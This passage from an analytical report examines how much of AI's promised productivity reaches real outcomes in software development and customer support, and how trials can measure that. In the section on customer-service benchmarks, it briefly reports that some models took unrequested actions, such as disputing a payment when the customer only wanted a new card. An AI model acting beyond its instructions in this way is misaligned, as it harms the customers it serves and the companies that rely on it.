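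They trace much of the loss to review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. So AI gave reviewers more code to check, and that code needed more work.

Some companies have reason to review AI's code more strictly. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, reports, citing the Financial Times, that after a series of outages Amazon required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The rule may well prevent outages, but it also gives more work to senior engineers, who have the least time for it.

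A different company kept up with the extra code by changing its review process. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limits.

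The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. He et al. attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI, because the rest of the rise happened for everyone at the same time, whether or not they used AI. Some of that shared rise may also come from AI, such as from better automated review, so AI's full effect lies between 1.5 and 2.1 times the earlier output.

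According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, the analytics firm GitClear found that daily users of AI produce about four times as much code as non-users but only about 12% more than they themselves did a year earlier. GitClear compared developers with their own past because early adopters had already produced far more than their colleagues.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The extra work was more often new features and bug fixes than routine upkeep. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. According to Scientific American, a report by the company Multitudes on more than 500 developers also found 27.2% more merged pull requests and signs of longer hours.

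Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests at the company | Before the target | April 2026 or shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
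| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is encouraging, but reverts are a coarse measure of quality, because teams revert a change when it fails visibly and soon, and a program can become harder to maintain for years without a single revert. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but say their measures miss defects and incidents, so they cannot rule out a decline in quality. They also measured pull requests, a middle stage in the table of gains above, rather than whether customers got more from the product.

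The company was also an unusually good place for AI to succeed. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code projects but by only about 12% in those begun before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Whether the extra pull requests were worth the added spending depends on what they did for customers.

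*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, a much larger company, from January to April 2026. During that time, Microsoft introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers control by typing commands. Engineers who adopted them in the first week merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers forecast they would have without the tools, with a margin of error from 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers based the forecast on the output of engineers who never used the tools.

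Most engineers at Microsoft already had older AI tools in their code editors, so the 24% gain is relative to a baseline that includes AI. The gain over no AI at all may be larger. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools, and they say this may have shaped their study. They did not measure quality, releases or reviewers' workload, so they cannot say how much of the gain reached customers.

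### Is the gap temporary?

One of several reasons to expect the gap between code and finished software to close is that people need time to learn the tools. At the company that set the target, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. But heavy users might have already been more productive. A study by He and colleagues found that the average gain fell from 1.32 times after three months to 1.27 after six, then rose to 1.41 after nine.

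Demirer and colleagues credit better models instead. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits stabilized over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when its underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. A study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5, but its test was weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The evidence leans toward better models, but nobody has separated the two causes well.

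The gap could widen at first if developers get better at producing code with AI or get a better model, because they then send more work to reviewers. It closes only if AI also speeds up the later stages or people move to those stages.

AI is reaching some of those stages. Autonomous agents raised the number of pull requests by 72% and commits by only 34%, which suggests that they help with more than writing code. Automated review is also spreading quickly, and Osmani cites GitHub's figure of more than 60 million reviews run by Copilot, ten times as many as less than a year earlier. In the weak-link model, a good automated reviewer is worth more than a faster coder, because it adds to the input that limits output.

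The main doubt is whether automated reviewers catch what people would have caught. The best evidence that they do is the flat revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied, but it covers less than a year. An AI that reviews code from a similar AI may also miss the same problems. Companies could test this by having people review a small random sample of the changes that only an AI has approved.

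Faster coding can also move the bottleneck to other work. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down anymore, but verification, code review and security do, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. Her team probably uses AI as heavily as any, so other companies may meet the same limits later.

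Companies can ease these limits without waiting for better AI. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that companies should make teams smaller and move people toward merging, releasing and maintaining software. The hypothetical calculation above, in which 50% more review raised the gain from 26% to 89%, roughly shows why this could help. It overstates the benefit, because reviewers need to know the code, and reassigning people does not by itself give them that knowledge.

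All of these data end by mid-2026, and the patches that maintainers rejected came from models released in 2025 or earlier. Since agents have improved quickly at the early and middle stages, the gap between the amount of code written and the amount of software released will probably narrow, at least in new projects with good automated tests. It may take longer to narrow for older programs, because much of what a reviewer needs to know about them has never been written down.

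Better coding is less likely to close the gap between releases and use. If people ignore most new apps because they already have enough, an AI that writes, reviews and publishes apps perfectly will mostly produce more apps that people ignore. Better coding may help more with software that a company builds for its own staff, since the people who ask for it usually intend to use it, but Demirer and colleagues had no data on such software.

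## How much of AI's promise has customer support realized?

Customer support has fewer stages than software development. When a support worker solves a customer's problem, the job is usually done, and nobody has to review or release the answer. Companies use AI either to suggest replies to a human worker, who decides what to send, or to answer customers directly.

### AI that suggests replies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large American company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small-business owners by chat. The AI, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best workers.

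The company introduced the AI mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. It could train only a few workers at a time, so people on the same team got the AI in different months. This made it possible to compare how workers' results changed when they got the AI with the results of colleagues who didn't have it. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a small randomized pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results.

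| Measure | Average before the AI | Change with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points; could be chance |
| Customer satisfaction | 80 | No real change |

Nearly all of the 15% gain came from speed. Workers handled more problems but solved about the same share of them as before. Chats were 8.5% shorter, which allows only about 9% more chats, so the rest of the gain came from handling more chats at once.

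The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems per hour with the AI, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. Workers with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The 2023 working paper version of *Generative AI at Work* reported slightly different gains, 14% on average and 34% for novices.

With the AI, the best workers resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's advice distracted these workers, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The AI was trained on chats like theirs, so they had little to learn from it.

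Workers followed only 38% of the suggestions on average. Those who followed the fewest in their first month became about 10% more productive, and those who followed the most about 25%. Workers who found the suggestions useful had more reason to follow them, so this doesn't prove that the first group should have followed more. Over the next few months, the workers who had followed the fewest began to follow more, which suggests they came to value the advice. But the best workers also followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had slipped.

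Some of the benefit seems to have lasted when the AI was unavailable. During software outages, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it. Outages were rare, so this estimate is imprecise, but it's a sign that workers learned from the suggestions and did not just copy them.

### Why more of the gain gets through

This setting avoids most of the losses described in earlier sections. The AI read the chat itself, so workers didn't have to describe the problem to it, as the Oxford participants did with their symptoms. Its advice appeared on the screen where they were working, while the customer was waiting, and they could often follow it just by sending a message. They could tell from the customer's reply within minutes whether the advice had worked, and a full-time worker got this feedback hundreds of times a month. There was usually another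 customer to help, so workers could use the time they saved to solve more problems, whereas in the weak-link model of software, extra code waits for reviewers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not test the AI alone, so their study can't show what share of the benchmarked value workers realized. It shows only that the gain was large and extended to an outcome close to what customers want.

### A randomized trial at Alibaba

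A larger trial found a smaller benefit. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 workers who answered shoppers' questions about refunds, exchanges and deliveries on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. All had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave half of them, chosen at random, an AI that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

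On an average day, workers with the AI used a suggestion in 28.7% of their chats, and about 18% of these workers never used one. The table therefore shows both the effect of having the AI and, for workers who used it because they were given access, the estimated effect of using it in every chat.

| Result | Effect of having the AI | Estimated effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
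| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers who returned with the same problem within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

The AI made the start of the chat faster, but that was a small part of the work. Workers took about 36 seconds to identify a problem, and the average chat lasted nearly eight minutes. The AI cut the time to identify a problem by 7.9%, or about 3 seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about 5 seconds. Workers also spent much of each chat waiting for the customer to reply, and the AI did not significantly speed up those replies.

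About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and the AI didn't change that rate. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determine what a worker can offer. An AI that proposes a refund sooner doesn't help a customer who isn't entitled to one. The higher ratings may still be a real benefit, since people prefer quick and attentive service even when the answer is the same.

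As in the American study, the weakest workers gained the most and the best got worse. Customer ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of workers and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. Customers of the highest-rated workers also returned slightly more often with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found signs that these workers spent more time on other chats after using the AI, so customers waited longer for replies.

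I would not trust the size of these differences. People with the worst results in one month usually improve somewhat the next month without any help. But the lowest-rated workers with the AI improved by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect, which implies that similar workers without it barely improved. The estimate for the best workers also implies that using the AI in every chat would lower their ratings by 1.5 points on a five-point scale, which seems too large a drop for slower replies to explain. The decline among the best workers is more believable because both studies found one, though it was small in the American study.

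Alibaba gave the AI to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

### Seven uses at one online retailer

The gain from an AI also depends heavily on the baseline. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared seven uses of generative AI at one large cross-border online retailer, which tested each in a randomized experiment between September 2023 and June 2024.

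| Use of AI | What the comparison group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation of the query | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Descriptions written by people, if any | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages on phones | Messages written by staff | Sales up 1.6%; could be chance |
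| Titles for Google ads | Titles written by people | Sales down 4.5%; could be chance |
| Contesting disputed payments | Sellers, then a few outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live support chats | Workers in the Philippines answering in English | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

The first five results come from the researchers' analysis of sales records. The last two come from the retailer's own analysts, who did not report margins of error.

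The chatbot had the largest effect on sales, but the comparison group got no help at all. In further experiments, Fang and colleagues found that the chatbot and human workers did about equally well. A chatbot that passed customers to a person when necessary raised sales by 25% over no service and by 11.5% over human workers alone, although the 11.5% is less certain. If both figures apply to the same kind of customer, human workers alone would have raised sales by about 12% (1.25 ÷ 1.115). So the chatbot raised sales by about 16% for a retailer with nobody to answer questions, but would add close to nothing, apart from any savings on wages, for one that already had enough staff.

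The other uses mostly improved on something that already worked. The ad titles may have failed because the retailer had not trained the model for advertising, so the model left out words that shoppers search for. The phone messages had a small effect partly because the experiment sent AI-written messages to only about 40% of the people in the AI group.

Higher sales don't always mean customers are better off, because a persuasive chatbot could sell people things they regret buying. Fang and colleagues found no sign of this, as customers did not return more products or leave worse reviews. However, the researchers were not fully independent, because two had been consultants for the retailer and a third had worked there.

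### AI that answers customers directly

The retailer's chatbot answered questions about products. An AI that replaces support staff also has to change bookings, issue refunds and refuse requests that break the rules. τ-bench, the customer service benchmark mentioned earlier, tests these skills by giving the AI a written policy and tools for changing the company's records. The AI passes a task only if the records are exactly right at the end and the customer gets all the required information.

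When *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) came out, the best models passed fewer than half of its tasks. Scores have since risen quickly, and harder versions have appeared. The table gives the best early score and a more recent one for each kind of task.

| Simulated task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail requests, by text | Under 50% (2024) | Over 80% (2026) |
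| Phone and internet problems, by text | — | 99.1% (2026) |
| Airline, retail and telecom requests, by voice | 30% (August 2025) | 67% (April 2026) |
| Banking requests that require searching company documents | 25.5% (March 2026) | 51.3% (December 2026) |

The telecom score comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom*, and the later banking score from its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Most of the others come from Sierra, which developed the benchmarks and also sells AI for customer service. Because the earlier and later banking scores come from different sources, they are only roughly comparable.

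The banking tasks are hard because the AI has to find the rules before it can follow them. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, each task draws on an average of 18.6 of 698 documents. Even when Sierra gave the models the right documents, they passed only about 40% of the tasks at launch. Some models did what the customer asked but also took steps without permission, such as disputing a payment when the customer only wanted a new card.

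A company also needs to know whether the AI gets the same request right every time. Sierra measured this by giving each task to a model four times. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of banking tasks on one attempt and 20.6% on all four. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed about 2% on all four attempts (0.374⁴). It therefore handles some kinds of request reliably and fails on others most of the time. A company that could tell these apart in advance could give the AI the requests it handles reliably and give people the rest.

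Voice is harder than text because callers have accents, interrupt and phone from noisy streets. In *τ-Voice* (2026), voice models passed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions, while GPT-5 passed 85% by text. An xAI model that reasons before it speaks later scored 67% in Sierra's *τ-voice*, which suggests that much of this gap may close soon.

These scores have errors in both directions. *J-tau* (2026), which builds a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that some of the original tasks have no solution or no single right answer, and that the way the benchmark combines scores inflates some models' results. Simulated customers also behave differently from real ones, as an earlier section explained.

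### Resolved or deflected?

Companies rarely judge their own AI by a standard as strict as τ-bench's. A case is resolved if the customer's problem is solved, and deflected if the customer gives up or is kept from reaching a person while the problem remains. A report that counts only the chats no person had to handle combines the two. A chatbot that told every customer to check the website would fail nearly every task in τ-bench but could do very well on that count.

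In this invented example, an AI takes 1,000 chats that human workers would previously have answered.

| What happened | Chats |
|---|---|
| The AI solved the problem | 400 |
| The AI gave an answer, but the customer came back with the same problem | 150 |
| The customer gave up or could not reach a person | 200 |
| The AI passed the customer to a person | 250 |

The company could truthfully report any of these rates:

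- 75% of chats needed no person (750 of 1,000).
- 73% of the customers who got an answer from the AI had their problem solved (400 of 550).
- 55% of customers got an answer from the AI (550 of 1,000).
- 40% of customers had their problem solved by the AI (400 of 1,000).

A manager who relied on the first figure might keep only a quarter of the staff. But if the 150 customers who came back insist on a person, and half of the 200 who gave up phone the company instead, staff will have to handle 250 + 150 + 100 = 500 cases, twice as many as the manager planned for. These cases are probably also harder than average, because the AI has dealt with the easy ones.

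Customers also return after talking to people, as 38% did at Alibaba, so evaluations should compare the AI's rate of repeat contacts with that of human workers on similar problems. According to Contrary Research, Sierra charges its clients only for successful resolutions, so a client has a good financial reason to check what counts as one.

### Companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI handled two-thirds of customer service chats within a month of launch and did the work of 700 people, according to Gizmodo. Neither figure measures how many customers had their problem solved. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Fortune (2025) reports that Klarna was hiring freelance customer service workers again.

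Klarna only partly reversed course. It was still not replacing most employees who left, and a spokesperson told Fortune that it was "still AI-first". Klarna described the new arrangement as a combination of AI and human support, according to Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. Klarna's experience is therefore better evidence that AI alone served some customers badly than that the AI was useless. It would be useful to know how often customers came back with the same problem before and after the change.

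The Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed its mind more completely. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI that answered the phone. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank said the AI had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank withdrew the cuts in August.

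The bank told HRD, in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its first assessment had not considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant. It did not say that the AI worked badly. Both sides could have been right about the calls, because the AI might have handled 2,000 calls a week while the total number of weekly calls grew by more than that. The AI would then have been useful, but the bank would still have needed the workers.

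Well-known reversals are a poor guide to how often AI fails in customer support, because a company that keeps a useful chatbot seldom makes the news. Surveys give a broader picture, though these cover managers' reports of staffing rather than customers' reports of their problems. The advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had cut staff because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and served more customers. A later Gartner (2026) survey found that 31% had made AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff or planned to by early 2027. Because the 31% includes planned layoffs, it doesn't show that actual layoffs rose by half.

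In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. Gartner also said that most recent cuts had more to do with the economy than with automation alone. If so, some companies will rehire because business improves, which won't show that the AI failed.

Some uses of generative AI have lasted. The retailer that Fang and colleagues studied went from a handful in 2023 to more than 40 in 2024 and more than 60 in 2025. It had tested its early uses in randomized experiments and could see which ones raised sales, so it had evidence for deciding which to keep.

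The 15% gain from suggested replies may become a poor guide to future gains as AI answers more of the easy questions directly, because the remaining agents will get a harder mix of cases. In the American study, the AI shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare topics, and 11% on the rarest. Those results come from GPT-3, a 2020 model, but they give some reason to think suggestions will still help agents with cases an AI can't finish alone.

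## How can realized value be measured?

Klarna announced that its AI handled two-thirds of its customer chats, but that figure can't show how those customers would have fared with a human worker. A company can find out by treating the introduction of a tool as an experiment. The steps are much the same for a hospital, a school or a software team:

1. Name the decision the tool should improve and the outcome that matters.
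2. Measure the baseline.
3. Log each link of the chain between the advice and the outcome.
4. Choose at random who gets access.
5. Compare everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it.

Measuring realized value starts with the decision the results will inform, because that decision determines what to compare. For example, a hospital that might let the AI act alone needs to compare cases decided by the AI alone, by staff with the AI, and by staff without it.

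The hospital should name its main measure before it sees any results. If it looks at 20 unrelated measures and the AI affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain that changes in process measures are easier to attribute to the AI than changes in outcomes such as deaths, which matter more but have many other causes. A trial can record both if the researchers say in advance which is the main measure.

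The hospital can measure the baseline by first running the software in shadow mode, with its advice hidden, as Penda did for half of its clinicians. This shows how often staff are right without help and how often the AI would have corrected them. McKinney and colleagues place this stage between tests on old records and a randomized trial. They also warn against giving the AI information that would not yet exist when the decision is made, such as an order for antibiotics when the AI is meant to detect sepsis.

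A comparison group that works during the same months is a better baseline than last year's results, because staff, patients and other software change from year to year. Some people in that group will use other chatbots. The hospital should record this rather than forbid it, since those chatbots are part of the baseline.

The logs should make it possible to fill in the formula for the realized gain:

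- For *u*, whether the person opened the advice, and whether it arrived before they had decided.
- For *q*, whether the AI was right given what the user typed, and whether it would have been right given a complete account.
- For *a* and *f*, the person's answer before and after they saw the advice.
- For *e*, whether the person carried out the choice.

People may answer carelessly if they know they will see the AI's answer next, as the kidney specialists may have done. It is therefore better to ask for a first answer in a random sample of cases than in all of them.

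Problems with carrying out a plan are easy to overlook. *Evaluating human-AI workflows for field research in viticulture* (Carvajal Janke, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared two plans for choosing grapevines to test for viruses in a California vineyard. The team sampled 41 of the 50 vines in the AI's plan (82%) and 97 of the 100 in the researchers' own plan. The AI's plan didn't explain how to replace a missing vine. This is a single comparison of two plans, but a judge who only read the AI's plan could easily have missed the problem.

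### Comparing everyone who was offered the tool

Suppose a health service offers 1,000 patients with high blood pressure an AI that advises them about their medicines, while 1,000 similar patients carry on as before. After six months, 53% of the first group and 50% of the second have their blood pressure under control. In the first group, 60% used the AI, as did 10% of the second group, who found it on their own.

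Researchers call the 3-point difference between the groups the intention-to-treat effect. It compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterward. The health service needs this number to decide whether to offer the AI, because some patients will always ignore the offer.

The service may also want to know how much the AI helped the people who used it. Comparing users with non-users would give the wrong answer, because people who try a health app tend to differ from people who don't. A fairer method divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in uptake, as in the formula that Naimi and Whitcomb (2024) give:

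```
effect on users = (outcome if offered − outcome if not offered)
                  / (uptake if offered − uptake if not offered)
                = 3 points / (0.60 − 0.10) = 6 points
```

The table shows why this works. It lists three kinds of patients, with invented results that nobody could observe directly.

| Kind of patient | Share of patients | Under control if not offered the AI | Under control if offered it |
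|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the AI only if offered it | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| Uses it either way | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Never uses it | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 53% |

The offer changes nothing for patients whose use of the AI didn't depend on it, so the whole 3-point difference comes from the other half, whose average gain must be 6 points. In the group that was offered the AI, about 62% of users and 40% of non-users have their blood pressure under control. Comparing those two figures would put the gain at about 22 points instead of 6.

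EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, gives two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the offer affects people only by getting them to use the tool. If the offer comes with a phone call that reminds patients to take their pills, some of the 3 points may come from the call, in which case 6 is too high. The second is that nobody would use the tool if they weren't offered it but decline it if they were, which is usually a safe assumption.

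The 6 points apply only to patients whose use depended on this particular offer. A stronger offer, such as a nurse who sets up the app, would reach different people, who might gain more or less. Dividing also doubles the margin of error along with the estimate, so the result is no more certain. EGAP adds that the method becomes unreliable when people use a tool to different degrees. The Alibaba estimates for using AI in every chat should therefore carry less weight than the effects of having access to it.

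### Assigning people, tasks, teams or clinics

A trial can randomly assign access to different units, and each choice has its own weakness.

| Unit | Advantage | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or customers | There are many of them | One worker serves both groups and uses what the AI taught them with everyone |
| Tasks | Each person provides their own comparison | People withhold tasks that they don't want to do without AI |
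| Workers | Employers usually give out tools this way | Workers pass the AI's advice on to colleagues, and the two groups may end up with different kinds of patients |
| Teams or clinics | Advice seldom leaks from one group to the other | There are few of them, and they differ in many ways |

If the AI helps patients gain 6 points, but the same doctor treats both groups and a third of the gain carries over to the comparison group, the trial will find a gain of only 4 points. Assigning individual patients to groups therefore suits tools that patients use themselves. When the AI advises professionals, assigning workers is usually better, provided each clinic has workers in both groups and those workers see similar numbers of patients. Assigning whole clinics makes sense when the tool changes how a team works together, as the stroke alerts in Houston did.

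Assigning tasks to be done with or without AI worked well in METR's first coding trial but badly in its second, when many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. This method also can't capture the value of work that developers would think of only because they have AI, since they list the tasks in advance.

If people refuse to give up a tool, researchers can randomly encourage its use instead of withholding it. EGAP describes a study that sent randomly chosen doctors letters urging them to give at-risk patients flu shots, then compared hospital visits for flu. A company could do the same by giving random employees training or a larger AI budget without restricting anyone else. The formula above then gives the effect on the people whom the encouragement persuaded, but not what would happen if everyone lost the tool.

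### Why outcome measures need large trials

Researchers usually want a trial with 80% power, meaning that if the AI really has an effect of a given size, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A common rule gives the number of people this takes:

```
people in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²
```

Here *p* is the average of the two groups' rates and *d* is the difference between them. If treatment failures fall from 2% to 1.6%, *p* is 0.018 and *d* is 0.004, so detecting the fall requires about 17,700 people in each group.

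| What the trial counts | Rate without the AI | Rate with it | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 35% | 29.5% | 1,160 |
| Treatment failures among very sick patients | 20% | 16% | 1,480 |
| Treatment failures among ordinary patients | 2% | 1% | 2,360 |
| Treatment failures among ordinary patients | 2% | 1.6% | 17,700 |
| Treatment failures among ordinary patients | 2% | 1.8% | 74,600 |

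Halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs, as the last two rows show. A trial that uses a process measure needs far fewer people because errors are much more common than bad outcomes. The Penda trial had about 4,700 patients in each group, which would give it only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1.6%. Outcome trials can also be smaller if they enroll sicker patients. In the second row, the AI still prevents a fifth of failures, but the trial needs only a twelfth as many people because failures are more common among sicker patients.

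Low uptake also makes trials expensive. Suppose an AI cuts failures from 2% to 1.2% among people who use it, but only half of the people offered it use it. The failure rate among everyone offered the AI is then 1.6%, and the trial needs 17,700 people per group, compared with 3,900 if everyone used it. Fixing the obvious obstacles to use first, as Penda did by making the alerts faster and coaching its clinicians, can therefore save a lot of money.

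Assigning whole clinics to each group increases the required sample size further, because patients at the same clinic resemble each other. The number of patients is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 500 patients per clinic and a ρ of only 0.005, the factor is about 3.5. Each group then needs about 62,000 patients in 124 clinics, compared with 36 clinics if ρ were 0.

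*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes researchers running volunteers through a draft laboratory test to see where problems arose. They concluded that small studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behavior rather than for statistical power, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They are right about studies that look for the points where AI advice fails to help users. The 30 transcripts from the Oxford trial explained more about why people failed than any average could. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs an estimate of its effect, which a description can't supply.

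### The net benefit of alerts

For software that sends alerts, researchers can estimate part of the value from records before anyone runs a trial. The calculation has to weigh correct alerts against false ones, which waste time or lead to needless treatment. Vickers and Elkin combined the two in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

```
net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)
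```

Here *n* is the number of patients, a true positive is a correct alert and a false positive is a false alarm. The threshold *t* is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. To this doctor, finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, so each unnecessary biopsy cancels a ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer.

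Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a dangerous infection. The software flags 60 of them, along with 180 patients who don't have it. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.06 − 0.18/9 = 0.04. This equals the net benefit of a system that finds 40 infections and raises no false alarms.

If staff act on half of the alerts and are no better than chance at choosing which, they treat 30 infected patients and 90 others. The net benefit is 0.03 − 0.09/9 = 0.02, half of what they would get by acting on every alert. If they could instead recognize 120 of the false alarms and ignored only those, they would still act on half of the alerts, but the net benefit would be 0.053, higher than if they acted on all of them.

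The usual calculation compares the software with treating everyone and treating no one. Neither is a realistic baseline in a hospital, where doctors find many infections themselves. If doctors would have treated 45 of the 60 infected patients it flags anyway, the alerts add only 15 correct treatments and still cause 180 unnecessary ones. The added net benefit is 0.015 − 0.02 = −0.005, so the hospital would be better off without the software. This can matter in practice, since the Epic sepsis model mostly flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

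Staff may also want to act on an alert but lack the means. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit that remains the realized net benefit. They studied a hypothetical model that recommends patients for intensive care in a hospital with, for example, only three free beds. The shortage reduced the benefit, and converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of it, although each false positive then did more harm. A hospital can estimate its realized net benefit this way before it turns the alerts on.

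Net benefit also detects when risk estimates are too high or too low, which the AUC can miss. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's risk estimates by ten. The AUC stays the same because the patients are still ranked in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer is now told that his risk is 4% and decides against a biopsy.

They also argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference could be due to chance. If one bus route home takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, a person in a hurry should take the first without waiting for more data. This rule is reasonable for a cheap tool that is easy to remove. The argument is weaker for a tool that could do serious harm or change how a whole clinic works, because a wrong choice would be hard to undo.

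The formula assumes that acting on a correct alert helps the patient as much as the doctor's threshold implies, which only a trial can test.

### When AI changes which work people do

A different problem arises when researchers measure productivity. People who get an AI start to do different work, so it is unclear which tasks should count. In May 2026 METR separated three measures of what it calls "uplift". Not everyone likes that word, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. The three measures are:

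- The gain on old tasks, meaning how much faster AI makes the mix of work that people did before they had it.
- The gain on new tasks, meaning how much faster AI makes the mix of work that they choose once they have it.
- The gain in value, meaning how much more their work is worth when they can choose their tasks freely.

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old mix of work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new mix would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%.

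If the engineer chooses tasks well and doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, the gain in value must be between 33% and 50%. With AI, the engineer could have done a third more of the old mix of tasks but preferred the new mix, so the new mix must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Before AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours but preferred the old mix, so the old mix must be worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, which limits the gain to 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the gain is 41%.

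*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general result. METR notes that the order can reverse in practice, for example when people misjudge where AI helps them.

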